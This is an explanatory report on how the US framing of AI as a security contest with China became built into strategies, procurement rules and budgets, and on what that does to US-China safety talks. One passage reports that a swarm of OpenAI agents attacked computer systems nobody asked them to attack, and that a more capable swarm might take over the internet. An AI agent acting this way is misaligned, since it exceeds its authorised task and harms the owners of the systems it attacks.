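# How the security framing of AI became built into institutions, and what that does to US-China safety cooperation

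## What does it mean for a security framing to be built into institutions?

Since about 2017 the US and Chinese governments have treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between rival powers, and both have written that view into defence strategies, investment rules, export controls and budgets. Since 2024 their officials have also met to discuss dangers that AI poses to both countries. The two approaches appeared in the same week of November 2026. On the 16th the US Commerce Department issued a rule that further restricts Chinese companies' use of the best AI chips through data centres in third countries, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Korea Times, 2026). On the 19th President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, according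 to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

The order of events that week is weak evidence either way. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The claim at issue, which concerns a longer period, is that once officials write a view of AI as a threat into statutes, agencies, jobs and budgets, the view outlasts the people who brought it in and limits what later governments can agree with the rival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue a version of this in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), writing that a national security approach can make swift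 action possible but also make global agreements harder to reach. The opposing view is that Washington and Beijing would distrust each other over AI whatever their rules were.

A security framing describes AI mainly as a threat or a strategic contest, so that unusual state measures seem justified. The framing becomes embedded in institutions when officials then build it into laws, mandates, staffing, procedures and budgets that outlast the speech that introduced it.

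### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The usual starting point is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. It is the main text of the Copenhagen School, named after the peace research institute where Buzan and Wæver worked. The book describes how people come to treat a danger as a matter of survival, a process it calls securitization, and leaves aside whether the danger is real.

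In Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The threatened thing, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or a local species. An audience, which may be the public or only a circle of political and military elites, then has to accept the declaration. Acceptance gives the actor grounds for emergency measures that ordinary rules would not have allowed. If the audience does not accept the declaration, the attempt has failed and is only a "securitizing move".

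Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea of a speech act, an utterance that changes something in the world, as when a couple marry by saying "I do". Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, but governments deal with road deaths through ordinary law, while since September 2001 they have answered terrorism with mass surveillance and war. Much of the difference comes from what leaders have persuaded audiences to accept. The threat may still be real, and calling AI policy "securitized" does not imply that it is mistaken.

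For AI, the actor might be a president or an expert commission, the referent object the country's military and economic position, and the emergency measure a ban on selling certain chips to certain buyers. The audience is harder to identify. Congress matters because it passes the laws and the funding, but chip firms and allied governments also matter because they have to carry out the rules, and they may not be persuaded. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max 2025) discusses the American effort to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. Max argues that the effort's success depends on whether European firms, publics and officials accept that story over their own good experience with the technology.

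The Copenhagen account fits a declaration of war better than an export licence. Scholars of the Paris School, including Didier Bigo, have argued that security also works through routine: databases, forms, surveillance systems and the professionals who run them. This is probably the more useful half of the theory for AI policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, presents the November 2026 chip rule on its website beside frequently asked questions and instructions for companies that want an exclusion. The same page lists imports, including timber, trucks and anthracite coal, that the Commerce Secretary is investigating for their effect on national security. These procedures can run without anyone feeling alarmed, since an official who joined last year and has no opinion about China will process an exclusion request much as the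 rule's drafter would.

### Threat and risk, nation and humanity

Officials can present AI as a security matter by describing it as a threat or as a source of risk. When they describe a threat, they name an enemy, stress urgency and justify exceptional steps such as secrecy. When they describe a risk, they point to conditions that could lead to harm, usually without naming an enemy, and justify precautions such as safety margins. In ordinary politics, officials weigh safety against other goods, and nobody claims a special status for it.

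Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied this distinction to twenty-five American texts on AI from government, technical organisations and the press, tagging passages with thirty codes and counting how often each appeared. They compared President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe AI with the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of the codes applied to the order and 3.34% of those applied to the commission's report. "Militarization" made up 1.60% and 10.67%, respectively. The researchers suggest that the type of office shapes the vocabulary. They suspect that the party in power does too, but call their evidence for this inconclusive.

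Counts like these measure vocabulary, which can mislead about policy. A government's rules are a better guide than its speeches to what it has built into its institutions. Biden signed the order, which is heavy with risk language, on October 30, 2023. Eighteen days later, his administration's licence requirement for advanced computing exports took effect. It was aimed at named rivals and covered companies headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) gives the effective date as November 17.

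Whose survival is at stake is a separate question from whether something is framed as a threat or a risk. National securitization makes a state the thing to protect. Macrosecuritization, a term from a 2009 article by Buzan and Wæver, treats something as a threat to all of humanity and places smaller security claims under that larger one. One example is a one-sentence statement from 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is an example of national securitization because it presents China as a threat to the United States, which it treats as representing the "free world".

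Nathan Sears argued in a 2023 doctoral thesis, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, that great powers can sometimes agree when they put humanity's survival first. When they put national survival first, rivalry pushes them to value power over everyone's safety, and Sears considered this the main reason past attempts at macrosecuritization failed. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, likewise find that none of the many attempts on nuclear weapons and climate change has succeeded. They trace the failures to the system of sovereign states. In the 1940s talks on international control of atomic energy, and again in the climate debates of 1987 to 1992, policymakers within that system came to regard the danger as something humanity could live with indefinitely. If that is right, the obstacle is much older than any AI rule, which supports those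 who doubt that the rules matter much. Successful macrosecuritization is also a demanding standard, since Washington and Moscow signed a series of arms control treaties without ever permanently macrosecuritizing the bomb.

National framings do not always work against cooperation either. A state that fears terrorists with AI-designed pathogens may require safeguards from its developers, which will make other states safer too. If the United States makes its companies protect the weights of their best models (the numbers that make up a trained system) against Chinese theft, the weights will also be harder for criminals to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give both examples and add that states dismantled their biological weapons programmes on national security grounds before negotiating the Biological Weapons Convention.

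When states guard against each other, each side's defensive preparations look like preparations for attack, and both end up less safe. Scholars of international politics call this the security dilemma. It therefore matters what an institution exists to guard against. An office that works on AI-aided pathogens may find a counterpart in Beijing with the same worry, unlike an office whose task is to keep China behind.

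### Why a policy can outlast its reasons

Path dependence is the tendency of an early choice to persist because it makes later alternatives harder to adopt. The best-known account of it in politics is a 2000 article by the political scientist Paul Pierson, *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, which drew on the economist W. Brian Arthur's work on competing technologies. Four mechanisms produce this persistence: set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. An agency that has already paid to set up a system has reason to keep using it, and its staff get better at running that system than they would be at running another. A rule becomes more useful once allies have matched it and firms have built their compliance software around it. Companies that expect a rule to last make plans that help it last. Pierson thought these forces were stronger in politics than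 in markets because politics has no price signal to expose a bad choice, politicians focus on the next election, and the people who design institutions often make them hard to change on purpose.

Policies also create their own supporters, an effect that political scientists call policy feedback. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both tried to shrink the welfare state and cut less than they had hoped. Pierson argued in a 1994 book that this was partly because welfare programmes had by then produced organised groups of beneficiaries. The equivalents for AI would be contractors, compliance lawyers, and agencies with a budget line to defend.

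A policy can stay in place after it stops being the best choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. A government chooses between policy A, strict controls on a rival, and policy B, lighter controls together with joint safety work. A gives a net benefit of 10 units a year and B gives 8, and each costs 6 units to set up. Over a four-year term, A comes to 40 − 6 = 34 and B to 32 − 6 = 26, so the government rightly picks A. After five years circumstances change, perhaps because the rival now makes its own chips and accidents worry everyone more. A now gives 7 units a year and B would give 9. Switching would gain 2 units a year, but it would cost 6 to set up B, plus 1 for every year A has been running, to cover broken contracts and retraining. A government that looks H years ahead will switch only if 2 × H is greater than 6 + t, where t is the number of years A has run.

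| Years A has run | Cost of switching | Next 4 years: stay / switch | Next 10 years: stay / switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 28 / 25 | 70 / 79 |
| 10 | 16 | 28 / 20 | 70 / 74 |
| 15 | 21 | 28 / 15 | 70 / 69 |

A government that looks four years ahead keeps the worse policy every time. One that looks ten years ahead would switch at year 5 or year 10, but by year 15 it too does better to stay, and the loss comes from not having switched earlier. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who criticize loose claims of lock-in, argue that an outcome is an error only if people knew of a better, feasible alternative at the time and passed it up.

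A would also have survived if A had kept giving 10 and B had kept giving 8, so an observer who saw only that A survived could not tell the two cases apart.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines nuclear weapons as a precedent. It presents the bomb as a cautionary tale in which states adopted a weapon partly because of its perceived benefits, even though relying on it is likely to lead to catastrophe in the long run.

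Kathleen Thelen, another political scientist, has objected to the view that institutions stay stable until a shock changes them. Her 2004 book *How Institutions Evolve* traces German vocational training back to an 1897 law that favoured craft masters, partly to counter the labour movement. The system changed without being torn down, and the unions came to defend it. With James Mahoney, Thelen later described four kinds of gradual change. New rules may displace old ones or be layered on top of them. Old rules may drift, as the world changes around an unchanged text, or officials may convert them to a new purpose.

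Conversion matters most for AI because it lets an institution continue with a different purpose. In 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which continued to evaluate AI models. A later government could restore the office's earlier purpose, or have CAISI, which now studies Chinese models, compare safety tests with Chinese colleagues.

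### Four tests of the claim

Put together, the theories turn a general worry about embedding into four things that one can check:

1. Survival: the institutions outlast changes of government.
2. Reversal cost: undoing them becomes more expensive as they age.
3. Defenders: organised groups, especially ones that the policy created or enriched, work to keep them.
4. Bargaining room: they alter what later negotiators can offer.

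A policy's survival through a change of party is the easiest sign to observe, but the weakest evidence that the security framing is built into institutions. In May 2026, under Trump, BIS confirmed that the Biden administration's chip licence requirement of November 2023 remained in force, even for foreign subsidiaries of the companies it covers, according to CM Trade Law. One would expect the same result if both administrations simply judged China a rival.

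Testing whether rules become harder to reverse with age requires comparing rules of different ages, but the quick examples of reversal all involve new rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended a rule extending controls to affiliates of certain listed companies for one year, starting that November, when the rule was about six weeks old. The Biden administration's worldwide licensing rule for AI chips dated from January 2025, and by May BIS had announced that it would rescind it. The formal rescission came only with the chip rule of November 2026, so the licensing rule had no practical effect for its last eighteen months. Little depended on either rule when officials stopped it, which is consistent with the idea that rules become harder to reverse as more comes to depend on them, but neither case shows how hard an old rule would be to undo.

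Congress is an obvious place to look for defenders of the controls. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed several tougher measures, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). But legislators may favour controls out of conviction, while policy feedback requires people who would lose money, staff or standing if the controls ended. A fair count also has to include groups with reason to oppose the controls, such as chipmakers that lose sales.

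Bargaining room is the most important of the four tests, since the other three could all come out positive without any effect on safety talks. One of the Senate proposals would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. If it became law, a president could no longer promise Xi such a licence with full confidence of delivering it. The president would have less to offer on trade, but the government might be as free as before to share a warning about a dangerous model. Max expects that technical cooperation on AI can continue alongside strategic rivalry, drawing on Tom Casier's finding that trade and energy cooperation between the European Union and Russia continued while security relations broke down. Bessent made the same assumption when he said that competition would not affect the military AI agreement.

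### Five steps of safety cooperation

Safety cooperation means joint action by rivals to reduce the dangers of AI. It ranges from a meeting to an inspected treaty, so a finding that institutions "block cooperation" is of little use until it specifies which kind. A scale of five steps helps:

1. Talks. American and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in September 2026, as Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported. It was the first under Trump, since officials of the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024.
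2. Stated principles. The human role in military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen belongs here. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. Trump also warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).
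3. A notice channel. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
4. Shared technical work. The best example comes from nuclear arms control. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at each.
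5. Verified limits. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 Washington and Moscow destroyed a whole class of missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

The higher steps on the scale demand much more than the lower ones. A dialogue takes officials' time and a hotline takes a little money. Joint technical work requires experts to share knowledge with a rival, which export controls exist to prevent, and verified limits would require outsiders to inspect data centres and laboratories. Embedded rules could therefore block the higher steps without affecting the lower ones.

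Some agreements don't fit neatly on this scale. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire category of weapon but has no inspectors, so it goes further than a stated principle but falls short of a verified limit. Rivals also don't always move up the scale in order. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping the size of underground nuclear tests, then argued for years over how to check compliance. The joint measurements of 1988 were meant to settle that argument, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

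## How did the idea of an AI race enter US strategy and defence policy?

The Pentagon was buying AI before its strategy treated the technology as a contest. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team called Project Maven to build software that picks out objects in drone video. In his memo Work mentioned increasingly capable competitors, but the team's first job was to help analysts who were tracking the Islamic State and had far more footage than they could watch. That July China's government published its plan to lead the world in AI. In January 2018 Defense Secretary Jim Mattis released a new National Defense Strategy, in which he made competition between states, rather than terrorism, the main concern of American defence. He named China and Russia as the competitors and listed AI among the technologies that would help the United States win future wars.

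Mattis set priorities in that document but created no AI office. His deputy, Patrick Shanahan, founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018. Any part of the department planning an AI project of more than $15 million a year then had to coordinate it with the center. In February 2019 the department published a summary of its first AI strategy, in which it gave the center the job of turning experiments into tools for the whole military. The department cited Chinese and Russian military investment in AI as a threat to American advantages, and also promised to lead in military ethics and AI safety.

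In 2022 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary under President Biden, merged the center with the department's data and digital service offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Trump's second administration kept that office and in 2025 placed it under the official in charge of research. The center and its successor have now lasted through two changes of party. That is weak evidence about the race framing, since any large military would probably have an AI office by now, even without a Chinese rival.

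### A commission with industry in the chair

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act it passed in August 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work was vice chair. Other members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Companies that hoped to sell AI to the government therefore helped advise it on why it needed the technology, although they also employed many of the people who understood AI best.

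In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners told Congress and the president that the country was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. They wanted the armed forces ready to use AI widely by 2025, a White House council on technology competition, an academy to train government technologists, and joint export controls with the Netherlands and Japan on the machines that make advanced chips. The commission could only make recommendations, and it closed that October. Schmidt then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a private body that hired the commission's executive director and continued its work.

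The commissioners also proposed that the United States affirm that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek the same commitment from Russia and China. Biden and Xi affirmed that principle together in November 2024. The commission described AI mainly as a contest with China, yet it had recommended one of the few AI principles that both governments later accepted.

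### From NSM-25 to the Action Plan

In National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed in October 2024, Biden told the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable models faster. He also told intelligence officials to review their priorities to better detect foreign threats to American AI firms. The AI Safety Institute became the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested, and had 180 days to seek to test at least two models before release. The State Department had 120 days to write a strategy on international AI rules, including guidance on dealing with competitors. In an accompanying framework, the White House banned some uses of AI, including removing humans from decisions on using nuclear weapons.

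Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered officials to write an action plan. *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published that July, describes a race for global dominance and lists more than ninety actions for federal agencies, most without deadlines. Under the plan, CAISI, the renamed safety institute, is to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and the Pentagon is to secure priority access to commercial computing power during a national emergency. NSM-25 stayed in force for more than sixteen months of Trump's second term.

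Pete Hegseth, who heads what the administration now calls the Department of War, issued the military's own AI strategy in January 2026. He called military AI a race in which speed wins, and judged that moving too slowly was riskier than deploying imperfectly aligned systems. He launched seven "pace-setting" projects, including work on drone swarms and on AI agents for planning battles, and set up a board to waive internal rules that slowed them. New models were to reach the forces within thirty days of their public release. He also gave procurement officials 180 days to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

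### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's new clause would have removed both. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the court's opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept the clause by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and on March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's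 products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth argued that commanders cannot fully rely on a weapon in wartime if its supplier can decide which lawful missions it will serve. Anthropic answered that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights.

Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, so it sued in two courts. They reached opposite results, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with it. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority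 rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic puts the cost of the designation in the billions of dollars.

The appeals court applied a 2018 procurement law. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) points out that such supply chain laws mainly address threats from foreign or hostile actors. Hegseth used one of them against an American company because of the limits the company had placed on its own product, which is close to what Thelen and Mahoney call conversion.

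The break was also incomplete despite the March 6 order. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, kept using an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, according to reporting that Fudan University cites.

### NSPM-11

On June 5, 2026, with both lawsuits undecided, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, NSPM-11. The text, which is public as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has four pillars:

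- Adoption: agencies are to remove barriers to rapid use and make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff.
- Adaptation: they are to take commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers and fit it to their missions, building their own where commercial products will not do.
- Assurance: systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and outsiders must not be able to disable them.
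- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders remain responsible for its use.

As part of assurance, agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause covers anything of this kind that a vendor could do, whatever it intends. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always switch it off, so the clause seems to favour copies that the government hosts itself. A vendor could also need approval to retire an old model or retrain one to refuse more requests. Fudan University cites an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, that links the clause directly to the Anthropic dispute.

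Under section 3(b), agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the four pillars, including contracts where the company is only a subcontractor. They may grant waivers of up to a year for urgent needs, and must report each one to two of the president's senior advisers within thirty days. The waivers would let an agency such as the NSA keep a model it cannot easily replace. The law firm Crowell told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that all four pillars would probably become contract requirements.

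The main duties and their deadlines, counted from June 5, are these:

| Section | Duty | Responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Update the directive on autonomy in weapons, then review it yearly | Secretary of War | September 3 |
| 3(c) | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems, White House budget office | September 3 |
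| 4(b) | Plan secure computing centres and a test range | White House science adviser and budget office | September 3 |
| 4(a) | Change procurement so that new models from several vendors arrive quickly | Secretary of War, intelligence agencies | October 3 |
| 4(c) | Form partnerships with companies to protect advanced AI | Secretaries of War and Energy, intelligence director, NSA | October 3 |
| 5(b) | Start a reserve of outside AI experts | Federal personnel office | October 3 |
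| 5(f) | Submit standard methods for testing AI | Secretary of War through the NSA, intelligence director | October 3 |
| 4(e) | Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI | Intelligence director | None |

The partnerships in section 4(c) address "malicious distillation attacks", among other threats. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs far less than building the stronger one. A rival can do it through ordinary customer accounts, without hacking. Anthropic had complained in February that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, were doing this to Claude on a large scale. The government now offers companies threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, and help with vetting staff and securing data centres. Participation is voluntary, but a laboratory that accepts will have intelligence officials involved in its hiring and security,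 and will come to depend on their help.

Section 4(e) covers foreign AI technology, its uses, and foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. The intelligence director coordinates the collection, and the secretary of state must plan how to share the findings with allies and partners. Analysts at Fudan University expect this sharing to rally allies against rivals. They also expect advanced AI to spread increasingly within separate blocs. The public text has no counterpart to the guidance on competitors that Biden had requested from the State Department. The administration still opened its AI dialogue with Beijing three months later.

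Commentators disagree about how much changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from governance first to speed first. EPIC, an American privacy group, treats the memorandum's references to civil liberties as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees considerable continuity in how responsibility runs through the chain of command, according to Fudan University. In his account, the larger change is that safeguards moved from international norms and testing by civilian bodies under Biden to military contracts and intelligence agencies under Trump.

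The text supports Horowitz on this point. Trump kept the demand for reliable and controllable systems and told agencies to prioritise research on them. Controllability here means the ability to monitor and correct a system, which civilian safety researchers also want. Both presidents also directed intelligence agencies towards foreign threats in AI. The guidance on competitors and the framework that came with NSM-25 disappeared.

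NSPM-11 is legally easy to undo. It gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, its programmes depend on money from Congress, and Trump ended NSM-25 with one sentence in section 3(f). A successor could do the same to NSPM-11, but would still inherit the contracts, test methods and staff built up under it.

### Measuring the language

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's coding study covered twenty-five texts, including a press sample from CNN and *The New York Times*. Across all of them, "security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "militarization" 575, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

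Advisory and defence-related bodies used the most threat language. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found 696 references to China in the interim report of Schmidt's commission. In a 2020 report from the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, "militarization" made up 43.7% of the codes they applied. In Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, "risk" made up 42.24%. A 2024 State Department text used neither threat nor risk language. Most texts from the technical groups treated AI as a danger to humanity, though Project 2025, a conservative policy agenda, presented the Chinese Communist Party as the problem.

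The choice of texts weakens the comparison. The Congressional Research Service report is called *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, so its large share of military codes partly reflects its assigned subject. The researchers also searched for documents that discussed AI as a security matter, a risk or an emerging threat, which excludes much ordinary AI policy.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They wanted to know what each government means by words that all three use, such as "safety". Their program slid a window of fifteen words along each text and recorded which words fell inside it together. They scored each pair of words x and y by how far it exceeded chance:

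NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ (−log₂ P(x,y))

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 1 means the words always appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as chance predicts. In the American texts, "safety" appeared in 280 windows and "robustness" in 15, and 14 windows contained both. The published scores imply about 2,000 windows, so by chance the two words would have appeared together in only about two. The formula gives a score of 0.383, the highest for any word paired with "safety" in the American texts.

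Guo and Zhang conclude that American officials treat safety as an engineering property of a system. In the EU texts, the word closest to "safety" is "health" (0.517), which fits product safety law. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is closest to "stability" (0.242). They call this structural incommensurability, meaning that governments use the same word but regulate different things. If they are right, an agreement between Washington and Beijing on "AI safety" could hide a disagreement about what it covers.

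Their evidence for the American part is thin. A window that advances one word at a time covers each occurrence of a word 15 times, so the count of 15 windows for both "robustness" and "reliability", the next word on the list, implies that each appears only once in the American texts. The only American document that Guo and Zhang name is Biden's 2023 order, and the dominant terms in their American network include privacy, discrimination and employment, which belong to civilian policy. Applying the method to Hegseth's strategy or NSPM-11 might reveal a different meaning of safety. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may differ from practice and that they studied a short period.

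### The planners' reasons and the critics' case

Defence planners expect rivals to adopt AI whatever Washington does. In NSPM-11, Trump accuses competitors of using autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, and earlier administrations of slowing American adoption. Planners also argue that a force whose software can find a target and pass on an order in minutes has an advantage over one that needs hours. They want overmatch, a margin of superiority large enough to deter an opponent from fighting. Private companies now build the best models and replace them every few months, so the ordinary pace of military purchasing leaves soldiers with worse tools than the public has. Trump also criticised dependence on a single vendor.

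Little of this depends on the competition being a race in the strict sense, with a finishing line and a winner. A planner could stop using the word "race" and still want faster procurement, several suppliers and good intelligence on Chinese systems.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University made an early case against framing AI development as a race in a 2018 conference paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can create insecurity and hinder cooperation even if nobody is racing. An actual race pushes developers to neglect safety. Winning could concentrate power in the hands of one state or company. They urged governments and researchers to present AI as a shared project instead.

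Cold War history offers some support for their first danger. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist, and the fear helped to expand the American arsenal. The effect of such talk is harder to isolate for AI, because officials on each side can say that they were responding to the other. China's national plan came three months after Project Maven, and Mattis's strategy followed six months later.

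In *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026), Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023, argued that neither the United States nor China is likely to achieve lasting dominance in AI. That weakens the case for accepting serious safety risks to gain a few months, but it does little to answer military planners' worry about falling behind, because a military can lose a war to an opponent that doesn't dominate AI in general.

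### What companies have asked for in the name of the race

When the White House invited comments on the Action Plan in early 2025, several AI companies cited competition with China in support of different policies, ranging from lighter regulation to tighter export controls. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted work, arguing that Chinese developers would do so anyway. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and more government testing of models for security risks. Google warned that the export rules of the time could burden American cloud companies.

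In May 2026 Anthropic returned to the theme in *2028*, a paper that said it was essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. The paper mainly recommended keeping advanced chips from Chinese laboratories. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, challenged the paper's assumption that the next two years would settle the contest. In January 2025 Amodei had published a similar pair of scenarios that put the decisive moment in 2026 or 2027, and the newsletter asked why the date had changed.

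Amodei had also maintained that slowing down was impossible. As Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, he argued in January 2026 that if democracies slowed, autocracies would continue. By September he had changed his mind. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

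He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed a voluntary slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

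The race argument also limits how far Amodei's plan to slow AI development can go. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) examines in *The Race to What?*, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow only by the size of their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could spend up to nine extra months on safety. Anything that widens the lead, including export controls, would then give them more time. Amodei therefore asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. From Beijing's perspective, the proposal means that China should accept a lasting disadvantage so that American companies can be careful, and the Chinese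 commerce ministry rejected it.

Opponents at home also used the race against him. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) cited Trump's posts that week on the importance of winning.

Bauschard, who accepts that the United States needs competitive AI, doubts that a lead can be measured well enough to rely on it in this way. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots and more AI in its factories, and a lead can vanish within a month. He also points to a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, on how Beijing might react if it believed that American companies were close to AI as capable as humans. Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt the American effort, before the advantage became permanent.

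## Where has the money gone, and who depends on it?

Congress has to provide the money for NSPM-11, and it does so by fiscal year. Fiscal 2027 runs from October 2026 to September 2027. The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for that year, 44% more than it had the year before. At the start of December 2026, the Pentagon was still running on a temporary funding law.

### What the budgets count

The Pentagon keeps changing what it counts as AI, so its totals are hard to compare across years. For fiscal 2020 it requested $927 million for AI and machine learning, including Project Maven, and another $3.7 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. For 2025 it requested $1.8 billion for AI. In its 2026 request it put autonomy under a separate heading, at $13.4 billion.

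The 2027 figures combine AI with CJADC2, a project to link the sensors and weapons of all the armed services in one network. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) puts the total at $58.5 billion. Of this, $46.0 billion would build an "AI Arsenal", mostly government-owned computing centres, and $6.8 billion would put AI into existing equipment and office systems. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Work's 2017 project, would share $2.3 billion with a targeting network, and research would get $2.2 billion. The total is 32 times the AI figure for 2025, but most of the increase would pay for buildings and chips.

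A separate $54.0 billion covers drones and other autonomous vehicles. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes weapons that shoot down drones in its total of more than $74 billion for drones.

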